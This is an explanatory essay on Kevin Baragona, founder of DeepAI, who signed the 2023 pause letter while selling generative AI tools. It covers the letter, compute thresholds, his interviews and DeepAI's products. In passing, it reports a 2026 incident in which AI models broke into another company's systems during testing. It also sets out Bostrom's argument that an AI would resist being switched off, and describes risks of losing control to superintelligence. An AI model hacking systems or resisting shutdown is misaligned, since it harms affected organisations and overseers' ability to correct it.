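# Kevin Baragona on running a generative AI company while warning of existential risk

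## Baragona, DeepAI and the 2023 call for a pause

Kevin Baragona is a software engineer who founded and runs DeepAI, a generative AI website where anyone can make pictures, short videos and music, or talk to a chatbot, by typing a request. In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Soon afterward, the online design magazine Creative Bloq interviewed him for *"Please stop me," says AI art generator founder*, in which he says, "Someone should stop the AI industry." When the interviewer asked whether this was a little contradictory, Baragona replied that DeepAI was his only livelihood.

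That reply may explain why he kept the company going, but it doesn't settle whether the two positions conflict. That depends on which part of the AI industry the letter's signatories wanted to stop and whether DeepAI belongs to it.

DeepAI dates its start to late 2016, but HostingAdvice's *How a Personal Project Turned Into Accessible Text, Image, and Video AI*, which draws on a 2024 interview with Baragona, gives 2017 as the founding year. Both dates could be right if the website went up in 2016 and the company was incorporated in 2017. Creative Bloq's reporter understood that the site began as a portal for AI news, while Baragona told HostingAdvice that for the first couple of years it was in effect a collection of tools for software developers. He later turned it towards the general public.

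A DeepAI press release of 5 April 2023, Send2Press' *DeepAI, The First Online Text-To-Image Generator, Sees Tenfold User Growth* (2023), also presents the company as the first to offer an online text-to-image generator. Fox News repeated this as fact in June 2023, in nearly the same words. Baragona was more careful with HostingAdvice, telling it that DeepAI was the first such service "as far as we know". All of these statements trace back to the company, so "first" is best read as DeepAI's own claim.

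### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Much of the argument about Baragona depends on the difference between the AI that DeepAI sells and the AI he fears. Four terms define this difference.

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. DeepAI's *AI Image Generator*, for example, turns a written description into a picture. Even if its pictures improve, it cannot draft a contract or find a bug in a program. DeepAI's chatbot fits the label less well, since users can ask it almost any question.

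Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. For example, a single AGI system could do the job of a lawyer, a programmer or a biologist as well as a good professional in each field. No such system existed when Baragona signed the letter. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month, was somewhere between an image generator and AGI. It could write code, legal prose and much else, with uneven results.

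Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would outdo the best physicists, military planners and programmers all at once, including at designing better AI. In *The AI Ban We Need*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2025) gives the usual reason for fearing such a system, which is that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more competent than any human.

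An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In the second case, people would survive but machines would make the important decisions. Forged photographs and mass unemployment can do great damage without being existential, since a society can recover from them. By the middle of 2023, many AI researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

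### What the letter asked for

Baragona signed the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale dangers. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

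Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside auditors were to check that developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic.

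The institute justified the pause by describing an "out-of-control race" among laboratories to build ever stronger systems whose workings and behaviour nobody, including their makers, could reliably predict or control. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions concern harms that existing systems could already contribute to, and the last two concern existential risks in the sense given above. The institute also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them, and replied, "That point is now."

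A signature on this text is weaker evidence of a person's views than an interview. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explains that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and the institute says that not all of them agree with it completely. It also admits that pranksters added false names in the first days. There is little reason to doubt Baragona's signature, since he answered questions about it in the press. But he was one of 27,565 signatories by early May 2023, he does not appear in the institute's printed selection of prominent signatories, and nothing suggests that he helped write the letter.

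### Who would have had to stop

The institute wanted a halt only to the training of new models above a certain level, which it reckoned only "a very small pool of actors" could do. "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general," the letter reads, and the institute added in its FAQs that it was not asking anyone to withdraw systems already on the market.

The exact level was less clear because the letter does not define a model's power, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* when the news broke. The institute later used the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and set a threshold there. Researchers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts GPT-4-class models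 at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If regulators had set the threshold at the top of that range, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a laboratory preparing a run of 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the threshold, would have had to stop. A company training an image model with 10^23 FLOP, one four-hundredth of the threshold, could have carried on. So could a company fine-tuning an existing model, which means giving it a comparatively small amount of extra training to change its style or improve one skill. The threshold would not have applied to a website that only ran somebody else's finished model for its visitors, because the website would not have been training anything.

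The proposed pause applied to particular activities rather than whole companies, so OpenAI itself could have kept selling GPT-4 throughout the six months. This helps to explain why Baragona was not the only seller of generative AI to sign. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, also signed. His company had helped to create Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known image generators of the time.

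The letter also proposed watermarking rules and liability for harm, which would affect any company whose tools produce realistic pictures, however little computation went into them. Baragona was therefore endorsing regulation that could well have applied to his own business, although he was not asking for anything that would halt it.

### What happened next

The laboratories did not pause. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", though it credited the letter with making it more respectable to voice deep fears about AI. After a year, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), conceded in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything" the companies had "sped up". By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Aguirre could also point to a burst of government activity, including an American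 executive order, the first global AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter brought about.

Aguirre was campaigning for regulation and had reason to stress the companies' haste, but the figures on computation support his point. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its records to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025 by xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who had signed the letter. Based on the trend at that time, Epoch AI's researchers expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The amount of computation that the institute had proposed as a ceiling in 2023 had become routine within three years.

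Two laboratories did halt some training in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a new letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. The halts were much shorter than six months, and each company decided on its own after something had gone wrong, whereas the 2023 signatories had wanted every leading laboratory to stop together, in advance, with a way to verify that they had. The Future of Life Institute has since strengthened its demand with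 a 2025 statement, signed by about 134,000 people, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

### Frontier developers and the companies that build on them

The institute's "very small pool of actors" refers to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a measurable definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training computation when it came out. The threshold therefore rises every year. A model of GPT-4's size was at the frontier in 2023 but would be well below it now.

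Many more companies build products on models that already exist. Some rent access to a frontier developer's model and pass their users' requests along to it. Others download an openly published model and run it on their own machines, perhaps after fine-tuning it. These companies mostly provide the website, the pricing and the choice of features. They spend far less on computation than frontier developers and do little to advance what AI can do, but they bring the technology to a great many people, and their revenue gives them a stake in its spread.

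DeepAI belongs with these companies, though imperfectly. In 2023 it hosted Stable Diffusion, but Baragona told Creative Bloq that it had also used open-source data sets "to fine-tune our own special models", so it does train models of some kind. HostingAdvice reports that in its early years the company worked on training large language models, the type of system behind modern chatbots, before the cost of making good ones pushed it towards smaller models. That account is the interviewer's paraphrase and gives no sizes or dates, but the stated reason is believable. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model trained on roughly as much computation as GPT-4, at a few tens of millions of dollars. A company that gave up on large models because they were too expensive was not about to train one above the letter's threshold.

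DeepAI has published no figures for the computation it uses, but from what Baragona and his interviewers have said, it is fairly safe to infer that the company is not a frontier developer. If the laboratories had agreed to the pause in March 2023, DeepAI could have kept its site running and continued fine-tuning small models. The most likely drawback for the company would have been a wait of six months or more for stronger models to build on.

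## What Baragona has said about the danger and about DeepAI

Baragona could sign the pause letter and keep DeepAI running without breaking the letter's terms. It is harder to establish whether he reasoned this way. He talked to at least seven outlets in 2023, mostly in short interviews, and his emphasis shifted from one outlet to the next.

### The interviews

Baragona's earliest comments were his strongest. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the letter, the Daily Mail quoted him calling superintelligence the "nuclear weapons of software". He also compared people fighting it to chimps at war with humans.

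When Creative Bloq spoke to him that spring, he said that AI would become "smarter than us" and that the question of what the industry was building kept him up at night. The one concrete danger he described was the more ordinary one that soon nobody would be able to tell what was real on the internet. He said he wasn't sure how his company or the world would deal with that. He gave another present-day example, this one involving narrow AI, to Erie News Now, a local broadcaster in Pennsylvania. He said that AI could use a single photo of someone's face to find potentially every other picture of that person online, and that some companies and governments already had the technology. He advised viewers to get informed, because "just being afraid is not going to help you".

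In June he told The Sun that he had moved away from "Team Accelerate", the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The same month he told Fox News that he was "a little bit conflicted". He loved what AI could do for people but thought that Pandora's box might already be open. Fox's reporter drew three major risks from the interview: massive disruption of society, large-scale job losses, and computers smarter than humans. Only the last is plausibly an existential risk, and the article does not mention extinction. Ideally, Baragona wanted AI to boost human activity without overtaking it.

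He was at his most optimistic in iTnews' *DeepAI founder on the risks of artificial intelligence*, which refers to congressional hearings on AI and so probably dates from the middle of 2023. He worried there about programmers, artists, writers and finance workers, all of whom AI was affecting at once. But he also thought an economic boom of some kind was "almost guaranteed", and that AI would most likely be really good for everyone's lives. This optimism is compatible with his recent talk of nuclear weapons and doomed chimps, since a person who gave AI a nine in ten chance of going well and a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe could honestly express both views. Baragona doesn't seem to have given a probability for either outcome, so it is hard to tell how worried he was.

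In a July 2023 interview with Unite.AI, a website about AI, Baragona again discussed the larger dangers, including the problem of controlling advanced AI and the risk of arms races. He guessed that AGI would arrive in five to ten years.

A year later, Baragona's comments were mostly about products. He told HostingAdvice in July 2024 that thinking machines that act like humans could be "utterly transformative" in ways that are hard to predict. He expected people to face questions about whether AI personalities have souls or deserve rights much sooner than they might think, but he gave no warning of extinction. Late in 2024, in PYMNTS's *Cooperating AI Agents Could Redefine How Consumers Shop and Sell*, he commented on a start-up's plan for an operating system to connect different companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. He worried that a few companies might control the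 system, charge premium prices and lock smaller businesses out. *Kevin Baragona*, an undated profile on Qwoted, a service for journalists seeking experts, summarises his comments on AI in finance. He points to an exploit involving $47,000 in cryptocurrency as a sign of how easily people can manipulate AI, and recommends that humans review high-risk transactions.

This is weak evidence that he has lost interest in the risks, because HostingAdvice covers web services and PYMNTS covers payments and commerce, so neither had much reason to ask about the end of humanity. Baragona has made no known statement about catastrophic risk in 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether he signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* names only famous signatories, such as Steve Wozniak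 and Prince Harry, so his absence from it is little evidence that he didn't sign.

### The argument for danger

Baragona gave reporters pieces of an argument, mostly in single sentences. Fitted together, they run roughly as follows:

1. AI is improving very quickly and already matches people in many kinds of work, or soon will.
2. If this continues, AI will become far smarter than people.
3. When two groups of very unequal intelligence come into conflict, the more intelligent group wins.
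4. People would not be able to keep a far smarter AI under control, and would end up in conflict with it.
5. Therefore superintelligence threatens humanity on the scale of nuclear weapons, and someone should stop or slow the work that leads to it.

Step 1 has the strongest support. Baragona said his alarm began with the "exponential progress" of the previous year, and models have improved a great deal since he made that remark.

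Step 2 assumes that the improvement will continue past the human level. Baragona's guess of five to ten years, made in July 2023, puts AGI between 2028 and 2033. More recent forecasts make this look cautious. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a higher bar than AGI, so the group's figures imply a roughly even chance that AGI will arrive before Baragona's range begins. The group's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and other forecasters may interpret that differently.

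A date for AGI is also not a date for superintelligence. People usually link the two by arguing that AI able to do the work of AI researchers could help build its own successors. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Baragona's comparison with chimps assumes the gap in intelligence and doesn't explain how it would arise.

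Step 3 depends entirely on that comparison. Humans do dominate chimps, and intelligence is a large part of the reason. But chimps did not design humans, choose what humans would want, or have a chance to test them first. AI developers can do all these things to some extent, and critics can fairly say that this changes the odds. The analogy is stronger than the word "war" suggests, though, because people have harmed chimps largely by clearing their forests for other purposes, without hostility. A superintelligent system might likewise do great damage in pursuit of some unrelated goal.

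The argument depends most on step 4, which Baragona mainly asserts. The comparison with chimps describes who would win a conflict but gives no reason to expect one. Other writers have tried to give a reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with almost any final goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach that goal. If he is right, conflict with people could arise without anyone intending it. Someone who rejects Bostrom's argument, or who thinks developers can train systems to accept correction, has little reason to accept Baragona's conclusion from what he told the press alone.

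His two comparisons also describe different dangers. A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own, so the threat comes from the governments that hold it and the race to build more. That fits his remarks to Unite.AI about arms races. In the comparison with chimps, the AI itself is the adversary, and it would hardly matter which company or country built it. Treaties and inspections might be enough to deal with the first danger, as they have partly done with nuclear weapons, but the second calls for a way to control the AI or a decision not to build it.

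### Four answers to the charge of contradiction

Why would someone who fears AI sell it? Baragona's remarks suggest four answers, which he tended to run together.

Baragona's bluntest explanation is money. In his reply to Creative Bloq, he referred to his "only livelihood". That doesn't justify his conduct, since people can earn a living from things they ought not to do. He also seems to concede that there is a tension between his warnings and his business, because he could have just said DeepAI was harmless if he had thought it plainly was.

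He also told Creative Bloq that he "wasn't worried about AI at all until a year ago", which dates his change of mind to about the spring of 2022. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 that April and released ChatGPT in November. His remark to The Sun about leaving "Team Accelerate" fits this account. A change of mind resolves the apparent conflict between founding an AI company in 2016 and signing the letter in 2023, but it doesn't explain why he kept running the company afterwards.

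The third answer is that DeepAI does some good. Baragona said that Google had made information very cheap, and argued that AI does the same for creativity. If the cost of creating things falls to zero, he told Creative Bloq, the world will have much more of it, from pictures and sound to "inventions, science, all of it". That would justify continuing to offer the tools if the benefits outweighed the harms. An image generator can give a painter thirty ideas in an afternoon, which is one of the uses he described, but producing many new inventions and scientific advances probably requires much more general systems, closer to the kind he fears. A year later, when HostingAdvice asked why it was important for the public to have such tools, he wasn't sure that it was and called them "something people want more than need", which is a good reason to sell a product but a weak one to weigh against a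 serious danger.

Only the remaining answer would remove the contradiction altogether. On this view, the gravest danger comes from AI that is smarter than people. DeepAI's tools are not that kind of AI, and offering them to the public does little to bring it closer. Baragona could therefore run DeepAI and still want the frontier developers to stop.

It is unclear whether Baragona himself separates the danger he warns about from DeepAI's products. In the Daily Mail, he reserved his worst comparisons for superintelligence, and he again discussed the prospect of AI smarter than humans with Creative Bloq and Fox News. The Sun, however, applies his phrase about nuclear weapons to current technology. If that version reflects his view, his warning also covers DeepAI's own chatbot and image generator. The Daily Mail's version fits better with his other remarks, and a newspaper could easily lose the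 qualification when shortening a quotation. But he may also have used the phrase loosely and meant different things by it on different days.

Baragona's own words give even less support to the other half of the answer, that DeepAI is on the safe side of the line. It was The Sun that described DeepAI as "more harmless", and Baragona does not appear to have told any interviewer that his company was acceptable because its systems were narrow or weak. The full argument is therefore a charitable reconstruction from things he did say. It also covers only the existential danger. He told Creative Bloq that existing AI was "almost too good" and "too disruptive", and he also worried about faked images and lost jobs. Because DeepAI sells image generators and chatbots, he cannot blame those harms on a superintelligence built by someone else.

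### A pause and free development

Baragona told iTnews that he favoured the six-month pause, but in the same interview he said he would advocate "not for specifically regulating AI but for strictly enforcing against specific harms", while letting the technology develop "as freely as possible". His main example was the deepfake, an AI-made recording or picture that passes for a real person. He wanted it to be a major crime to trick people into thinking that someone else is speaking, and he said that deepfakes should not exist at all.

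These positions conflict if taken literally, because a pause restricts development and the letter he signed also called for new regulators dedicated to AI.

These positions could be reconciled by halting only the most powerful systems and letting the rest develop freely, but Baragona did not make that distinction when he spoke to iTnews. He said that "the technology" should develop freely, and he was talking about AI in general. The letter does suggest such a distinction. Its closing passage, which the forum post *FLI open letter* reproduces, expresses hope for a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the rewards of existing systems and society has time to adapt.

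Another reading, which the interview supports better, is that he had given up on the pause and was describing a second-best policy. He accepted that a pause was unlikely to happen soon and called the letter "a symbolic move" that had got people thinking. He also doubted that American politicians of either party could work together on anything so complex. He told Fox News that regulation could help, but he was equally doubtful about Washington. Someone with so little faith in lawmakers might well prefer a simple ban on particular harms to a large new system of rules. The drawback of this reading is that it makes his signature look more like a gesture than a demand.

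Even as a second-best policy, punishing specific harms doesn't address the danger that he described to the Daily Mail. Punishment works when there are offenders to catch and a society left to prosecute them. The authorities can prosecute someone who fakes a politician's speech, and the threat of prison may deter the next forger, but a war that humanity lost would leave no society to prosecute anyone. If superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons, the rules have to apply before anyone builds it, much as governments restrict access to enriched uranium without waiting for an explosion.

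Connor Leahy, another head of an AI company who signed the letter, treats deepfake regulation as a first step towards dealing with existential risk and combines it with a moratorium on large-scale AI experiments, Perrigo (2024) reports in *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. Leahy would also make the developers of deepfake technology liable, which would affect companies that supply the tools, whereas Baragona spoke of punishing those who make a deepfake to deceive.

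## What DeepAI sells and the charge of inconsistency

Leahy's proposal would make suppliers like DeepAI liable, and DeepAI supplies far more now than it did when Baragona signed the pause letter. The company's products are better evidence than his interviews of how much its business differs from the AI he fears.

### The products in 2023 and 2026

In spring 2023, DeepAI's main attraction was an image generator that drew pictures in fixed styles. Creative Bloq's reporter thought it "nowhere near as powerful" as its best-known rivals and found that it didn't strictly follow instructions. Visitors could also talk to chatbots with set personalities, such as a "drunk friend" or a "motivational coach". Developers could use DeepAI's programming interfaces (APIs) to send it requests from their own software, so a greeting-card website, for example, could order a picture automatically.

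By September 2026 DeepAI's site offered spoken conversation, video and music generators, and a chatbot that could browse the internet. The company charged $9.99 a month for its Pro subscription, twice the $4.99 it had advertised the previous December. It said it was answering questions for "more than 5% of Americans", or roughly 17 million people. It didn't explain how it counted them or over what period, so the figure could mean regular users or everyone who had ever opened the site.

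DeepAI also takes on custom work for governments, nonprofits and research organisations. It says that it searched 2.4 million satellite images in four weeks for a survey of palm trees in the United Arab Emirates, and that it built systems to monitor endangered species for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. The company is the only source for these claims, as it is for the one about its reach.

The biggest change is in the chatbot. In 2023 Baragona said little about the models behind the site beyond naming Stable Diffusion and mentioning some fine-tuning. By November 2026 DeepAI's pricing page listed 21 chat models from other developers, including recent flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepAI sorts them into three tiers. The monthly allowances below come from Toolradar, a software comparison site.

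| Tier | Some of the models | Price of an extra message | Messages included in Pro each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Llama 3.3 | about 0.3¢ | 2,000 |
| Genius | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.3 | 2¢ | 250 |
| Super Genius | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 Argon | about 6¢ | 30 |

### The charge

Creative Bloq put the charge to Baragona as a mild question. A harsher critic could say that he either doesn't believe his own warning or is ignoring it. The critic could point out that he compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and wants someone to stop the AI industry, yet runs an AI company and could start by closing it. He sells access to some of the most advanced models in the world, which brings their makers money and customers. In The Sun's *AI scientists are developing a ‘digital brain’ that will surpass humans*, he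 complained that people build this technology because "it's fun and I can do it". A year later he told HostingAdvice that DeepAI was "building tools that people really like".

Judging from his interviews, Baragona would reply that DeepAI's tools are a different kind of thing from the AI he fears and do little to bring it closer. This defense works only if the tools are narrow, or at least if DeepAI contributes little to frontier AI, whether through its own research or through the money and demand it sends to other companies.

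### Are the tools narrow?

The image generator and the conservation work are both narrow. A system that finds palm trees in satellite photographs can't do much else, and improving it doesn't bring anyone noticeably closer to superintelligence. If DeepAI sold only tools like these, the reply would nearly settle the question of existential danger.

The chatbot is harder to defend this way. In 2024, HostingAdvice already listed editing, poetry, trivia games, news updates and writing code among its uses. A subscriber can now put almost any question to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 through DeepAI, and the company also offers a desktop app, DeepAI Code. These are general-purpose systems. Their makers trained the Super Genius models after the letter's signatories had asked laboratories to stop at the level of GPT-4. Selling them doesn't break the letter's terms, but it means DeepAI markets the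 results of the development that Baragona wanted to interrupt.

He could make a weaker claim, that these models are general but not superintelligent, and that using one through DeepAI is no more dangerous than using it on its maker's own site. This is reasonable for today's models but becomes less so as they improve. If Baragona's forecast is right, a company that keeps adding the newest models will eventually sell AGI unless it decides to stop at some point. He told HostingAdvice that DeepAI tests each model before adopting it and generally uses it only "if it's better than we had before". The tests he described were about quality, including how often a model makes things up. He didn't mention any level of ability that DeepAI would refuse to sell.

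### Does DeepAI advance the frontier?

DeepAI does very little to advance the frontier directly. Reselling GPT-6 Astra doesn't make the model more capable, and fine-tuning a small image model doesn't give the leading laboratories any knowledge they need. Three of the chat models, DeepAI Standard, DeepAI Genius and DeepAI Super Genius, carry the company's own name, but it doesn't say whether it trained them or relabeled other developers' models. Relabeling seems more likely, at least for the top tier, because DeepAI gave up training large language models due to the cost.

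The company's early aims were more ambitious. *DeepAI*, an undated profile on the recruitment site Employbl, describes a mission to "accelerate the world's transition to artificial intelligence". It lists five to ten employees and names Peter Griggs and Baragona as founders. The main product at the time was Zendo, an AI agent that anyone could teach a new visual task in minutes. The company wanted to extend Zendo to all kinds of tasks and ultimately build "a more generally intelligent agent" that anyone could use.

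This goal falls well short of superintelligence, and start-ups often describe their plans grandly. Still, DeepAI once hoped to move from narrow AI towards general AI, which makes it harder to argue that the company always kept to harmless tools. The profile probably predates Baragona's change of mind in 2022, because Zendo doesn't appear among the products that reporters described the following year. If so, the profile supports his account that he once belonged to "Team Accelerate".

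So the reply is sound on DeepAI's direct contribution, but Baragona can't take much credit for restraint. A company that stopped for lack of money could start again if training became cheaper or an investor offered to pay, and Baragona has not publicly ruled that out.

### Money and demand

DeepAI could still help the frontier developers indirectly. When a subscriber sends a message to Claude Opus 5.5, DeepAI has to pass it to Anthropic or to a cloud company that hosts the model. These companies usually charge by the amount of text sent and received. Some of the subscriber's money therefore reaches Anthropic, which can spend it on training the next model. But DeepAI can run openly published models such as Llama 3.3 on rented machines without paying their developer for each message.

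Nobody outside the company knows how large these payments are, but its prices give a rough sense of scale. If DeepAI had 100,000 subscribers, a number chosen only for illustration, and each used all 30 Super Genius messages every month, those messages would come to about $2.25 million a year at the price DeepAI charges for extra ones, which is just under $1.90 for 30. Several developers would share that sum after DeepAI took its margin, though the cheaper tiers would add to it. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost far more than $2.25 million to train. Payments on this scale would be useful income for a developer, but its ability to build its next model wouldn't depend on them.

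DeepAI also adds to demand for AI models. Free users can try Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and some may get used to them and later subscribe to Anthropic or OpenAI directly. More users help developers persuade investors to pay for larger models. It is hard to say how much of this demand DeepAI creates rather than redirects.

Baragona could reply that closing a small firm would change very little. If DeepAI shut down, many of its users would go to ChatGPT or another reseller, and OpenAI might earn more from them without a middleman. The closure would probably have little effect on frontier AI development even if DeepAI has the 17 million users it claims, because nearly all of them could find a similar chatbot elsewhere.

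But every reseller can give the same excuse, and together they may bring the frontier developers far more money than any one of them does. The developers can also use the excuse, by saying that a rival would build the next model anyway. Baragona recognised this problem when he told The Sun that leading experts and other countries, especially China, would have to agree to stop the arms race, and that this wouldn't happen because "we're trapped in a highly competitive mindset". If he accepts the excuse for DeepAI, he needs a reason to reject it for OpenAI. The best reason is probably that a leading laboratory could plausibly slow the race a little by stopping, while DeepAI could not.

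He could also say that a person can support a rule for everyone without first following it alone. A factory owner can favour a limit on pollution without fitting expensive filters before the law requires them, because customers might move to a dirtier and cheaper rival. The owner isn't a hypocrite, and neither is someone who keeps running an AI company while asking all the leading laboratories to pause together.

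The comparison favors Baragona a little too much. The factory owner offers to accept the same burden as everyone else, whereas the pause would have fallen mostly on the frontier developers, and DeepAI would only have had to wait for better models. The comparison also doesn't excuse him from taking smaller steps, such as selling only models below a certain level of ability or giving some of DeepAI's income to research on controlling advanced AI. Limiting the models would probably lose him customers, but it would hurt him far less than closing the company. DeepAI's current list of models suggests that he hasn't limited them.

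### Photorealism and deepfakes

So far the defence has relied on the difference between DeepAI's products and superintelligence. That difference doesn't answer the objection about forged pictures, because even a narrow image generator can produce them.

Baragona's position on these harms looks awkward even within a single interview. He told Creative Bloq that more photorealism was the number one request from users and that DeepAI would "probably increase the photorealism gradually over time". In the same interview he worried about telling real from fake online, a concern he repeated to Fox News that June. DeepAI went ahead with the plan. In an undated newsletter, it offered paying users a new generator with "nearly-photorealistic quality", and by September 2026 it listed "photorealistic" first among its styles. Visitors can use the generator's core features without signing up.

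Photorealistic images aren't necessarily deepfakes. A lifelike picture of a dolphin on a bicycle deceives hardly anyone, and plenty of people want realistic pictures for advertisements or book covers. The danger comes when a tool will also depict a real, recognisable person doing something that never happened. DeepAI doesn't advertise face-swapping or voice-cloning among its main tools, but preventing misuse becomes more important as its pictures become more lifelike.

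DeepAI's written rules are strict. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit users from making digital replicas of people without the necessary consent, impersonating anyone, or depicting a person in a "false, misleading, or deceptive manner". They also ban sexually explicit and election-related content. These terms improve on an older, undated version, which had general bans on harmful falsehoods and defamation but no specific rule on digital replicas.

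Enforcement is much weaker. DeepAI disclaims any duty to monitor what users make and reserves the right to decide when to enforce its rules. It can suspend offenders, but that does little to deter someone who never needed an account. The terms also require users to cover DeepAI's losses from claims over their content, and in most cases they cap DeepAI's liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what that user has paid. Neither the terms nor the image generator's page describes a filter that blocks pictures of real people. DeepAI may have an unadvertised one, or it may rely on outside models that block such requests.

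Other websites' experience suggests that written rules do little by themselves. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports that people shared many models with labels such as "porn" or "nude", even though using them to make intimate images of people without consent broke the hosting sites' terms. Those sites distribute models for people to run themselves, so they have less control than DeepAI over what users make. The study's lead author, Will Hawkins, called for stronger technical safeguards and more active enforcement.

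The same research gives Baragona some support on a different point, since it found that someone could adapt a model to imitate a particular person with as few as 20 pictures, an ordinary computer and 15 minutes of processing. Closing DeepAI would therefore do little to reduce the world's supply of deepfakes. But if someone used DeepAI to make a fake nude of a classmate, DeepAI would still have made that picture, and the victim would take no comfort from knowing that another program could have done it.

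Waiting for a common rule is a poor excuse here as well. DeepAI can't end a race between laboratories by itself, but it can make its own image generator safer. It could block requests that name real people, require an account for photorealistic pictures, or put a hidden watermark in every image. Each measure would do some good even if no competitor copied it. DeepAI would probably lose some customers, which may matter to Baragona, who called the company his only livelihood.

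Baragona's standard appears stricter than his company's practice. He told The Sun that "we should not deploy technology that is immoral", such as deepfakes. That standard holds the companies that release the tools responsible, as well as the people who misuse them. DeepAI's terms put most of the responsibility on the user. The company offers a detector for AI-made images, but it also offers an "AI Humanizer". Tools of that name usually rewrite a chatbot's text to read as if a person wrote it.

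## The charge of hype

A cynic would say that warning about AI helps a company that sells it, even though doing both looks inconsistent. A warning of catastrophe implies that the technology is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. It also gets the speaker free publicity in newspapers. And if lawmakers take the warning seriously, they may write rules that favor the speaker's company over its rivals.

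No critic appears to have made this charge against Baragona by name. Creative Bloq's reporter asked him about a contradiction but didn't suggest that he was trying to attract business. The critics who did talk about hype were criticizing the Future of Life Institute, the pause letter's famous signatories and the largest AI companies. Some of their arguments poorly fit a company of DeepAI's size.

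### The critics and their targets

One early complaint was that the letter would help OpenAI's competitors. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, published on 30 March 2023, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis pointed out that a limit at GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. He argued that if the drafters had really wanted to reduce the danger, they could have set a much lower limit and asked for a longer pause. He accepted that the letter was right about several risks, including loss of control.

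The next day, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported objections from researchers whose work the letter had cited. One was Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. She told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute).

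Mitchell and her co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, then accused the letter's drafters of "fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises their view that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their examples, which include exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from these harms and the companies responsible. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, made a similar argument with Sayash Kapoor and added that the letter "plays right into the hands of the companies it seeks to regulate".

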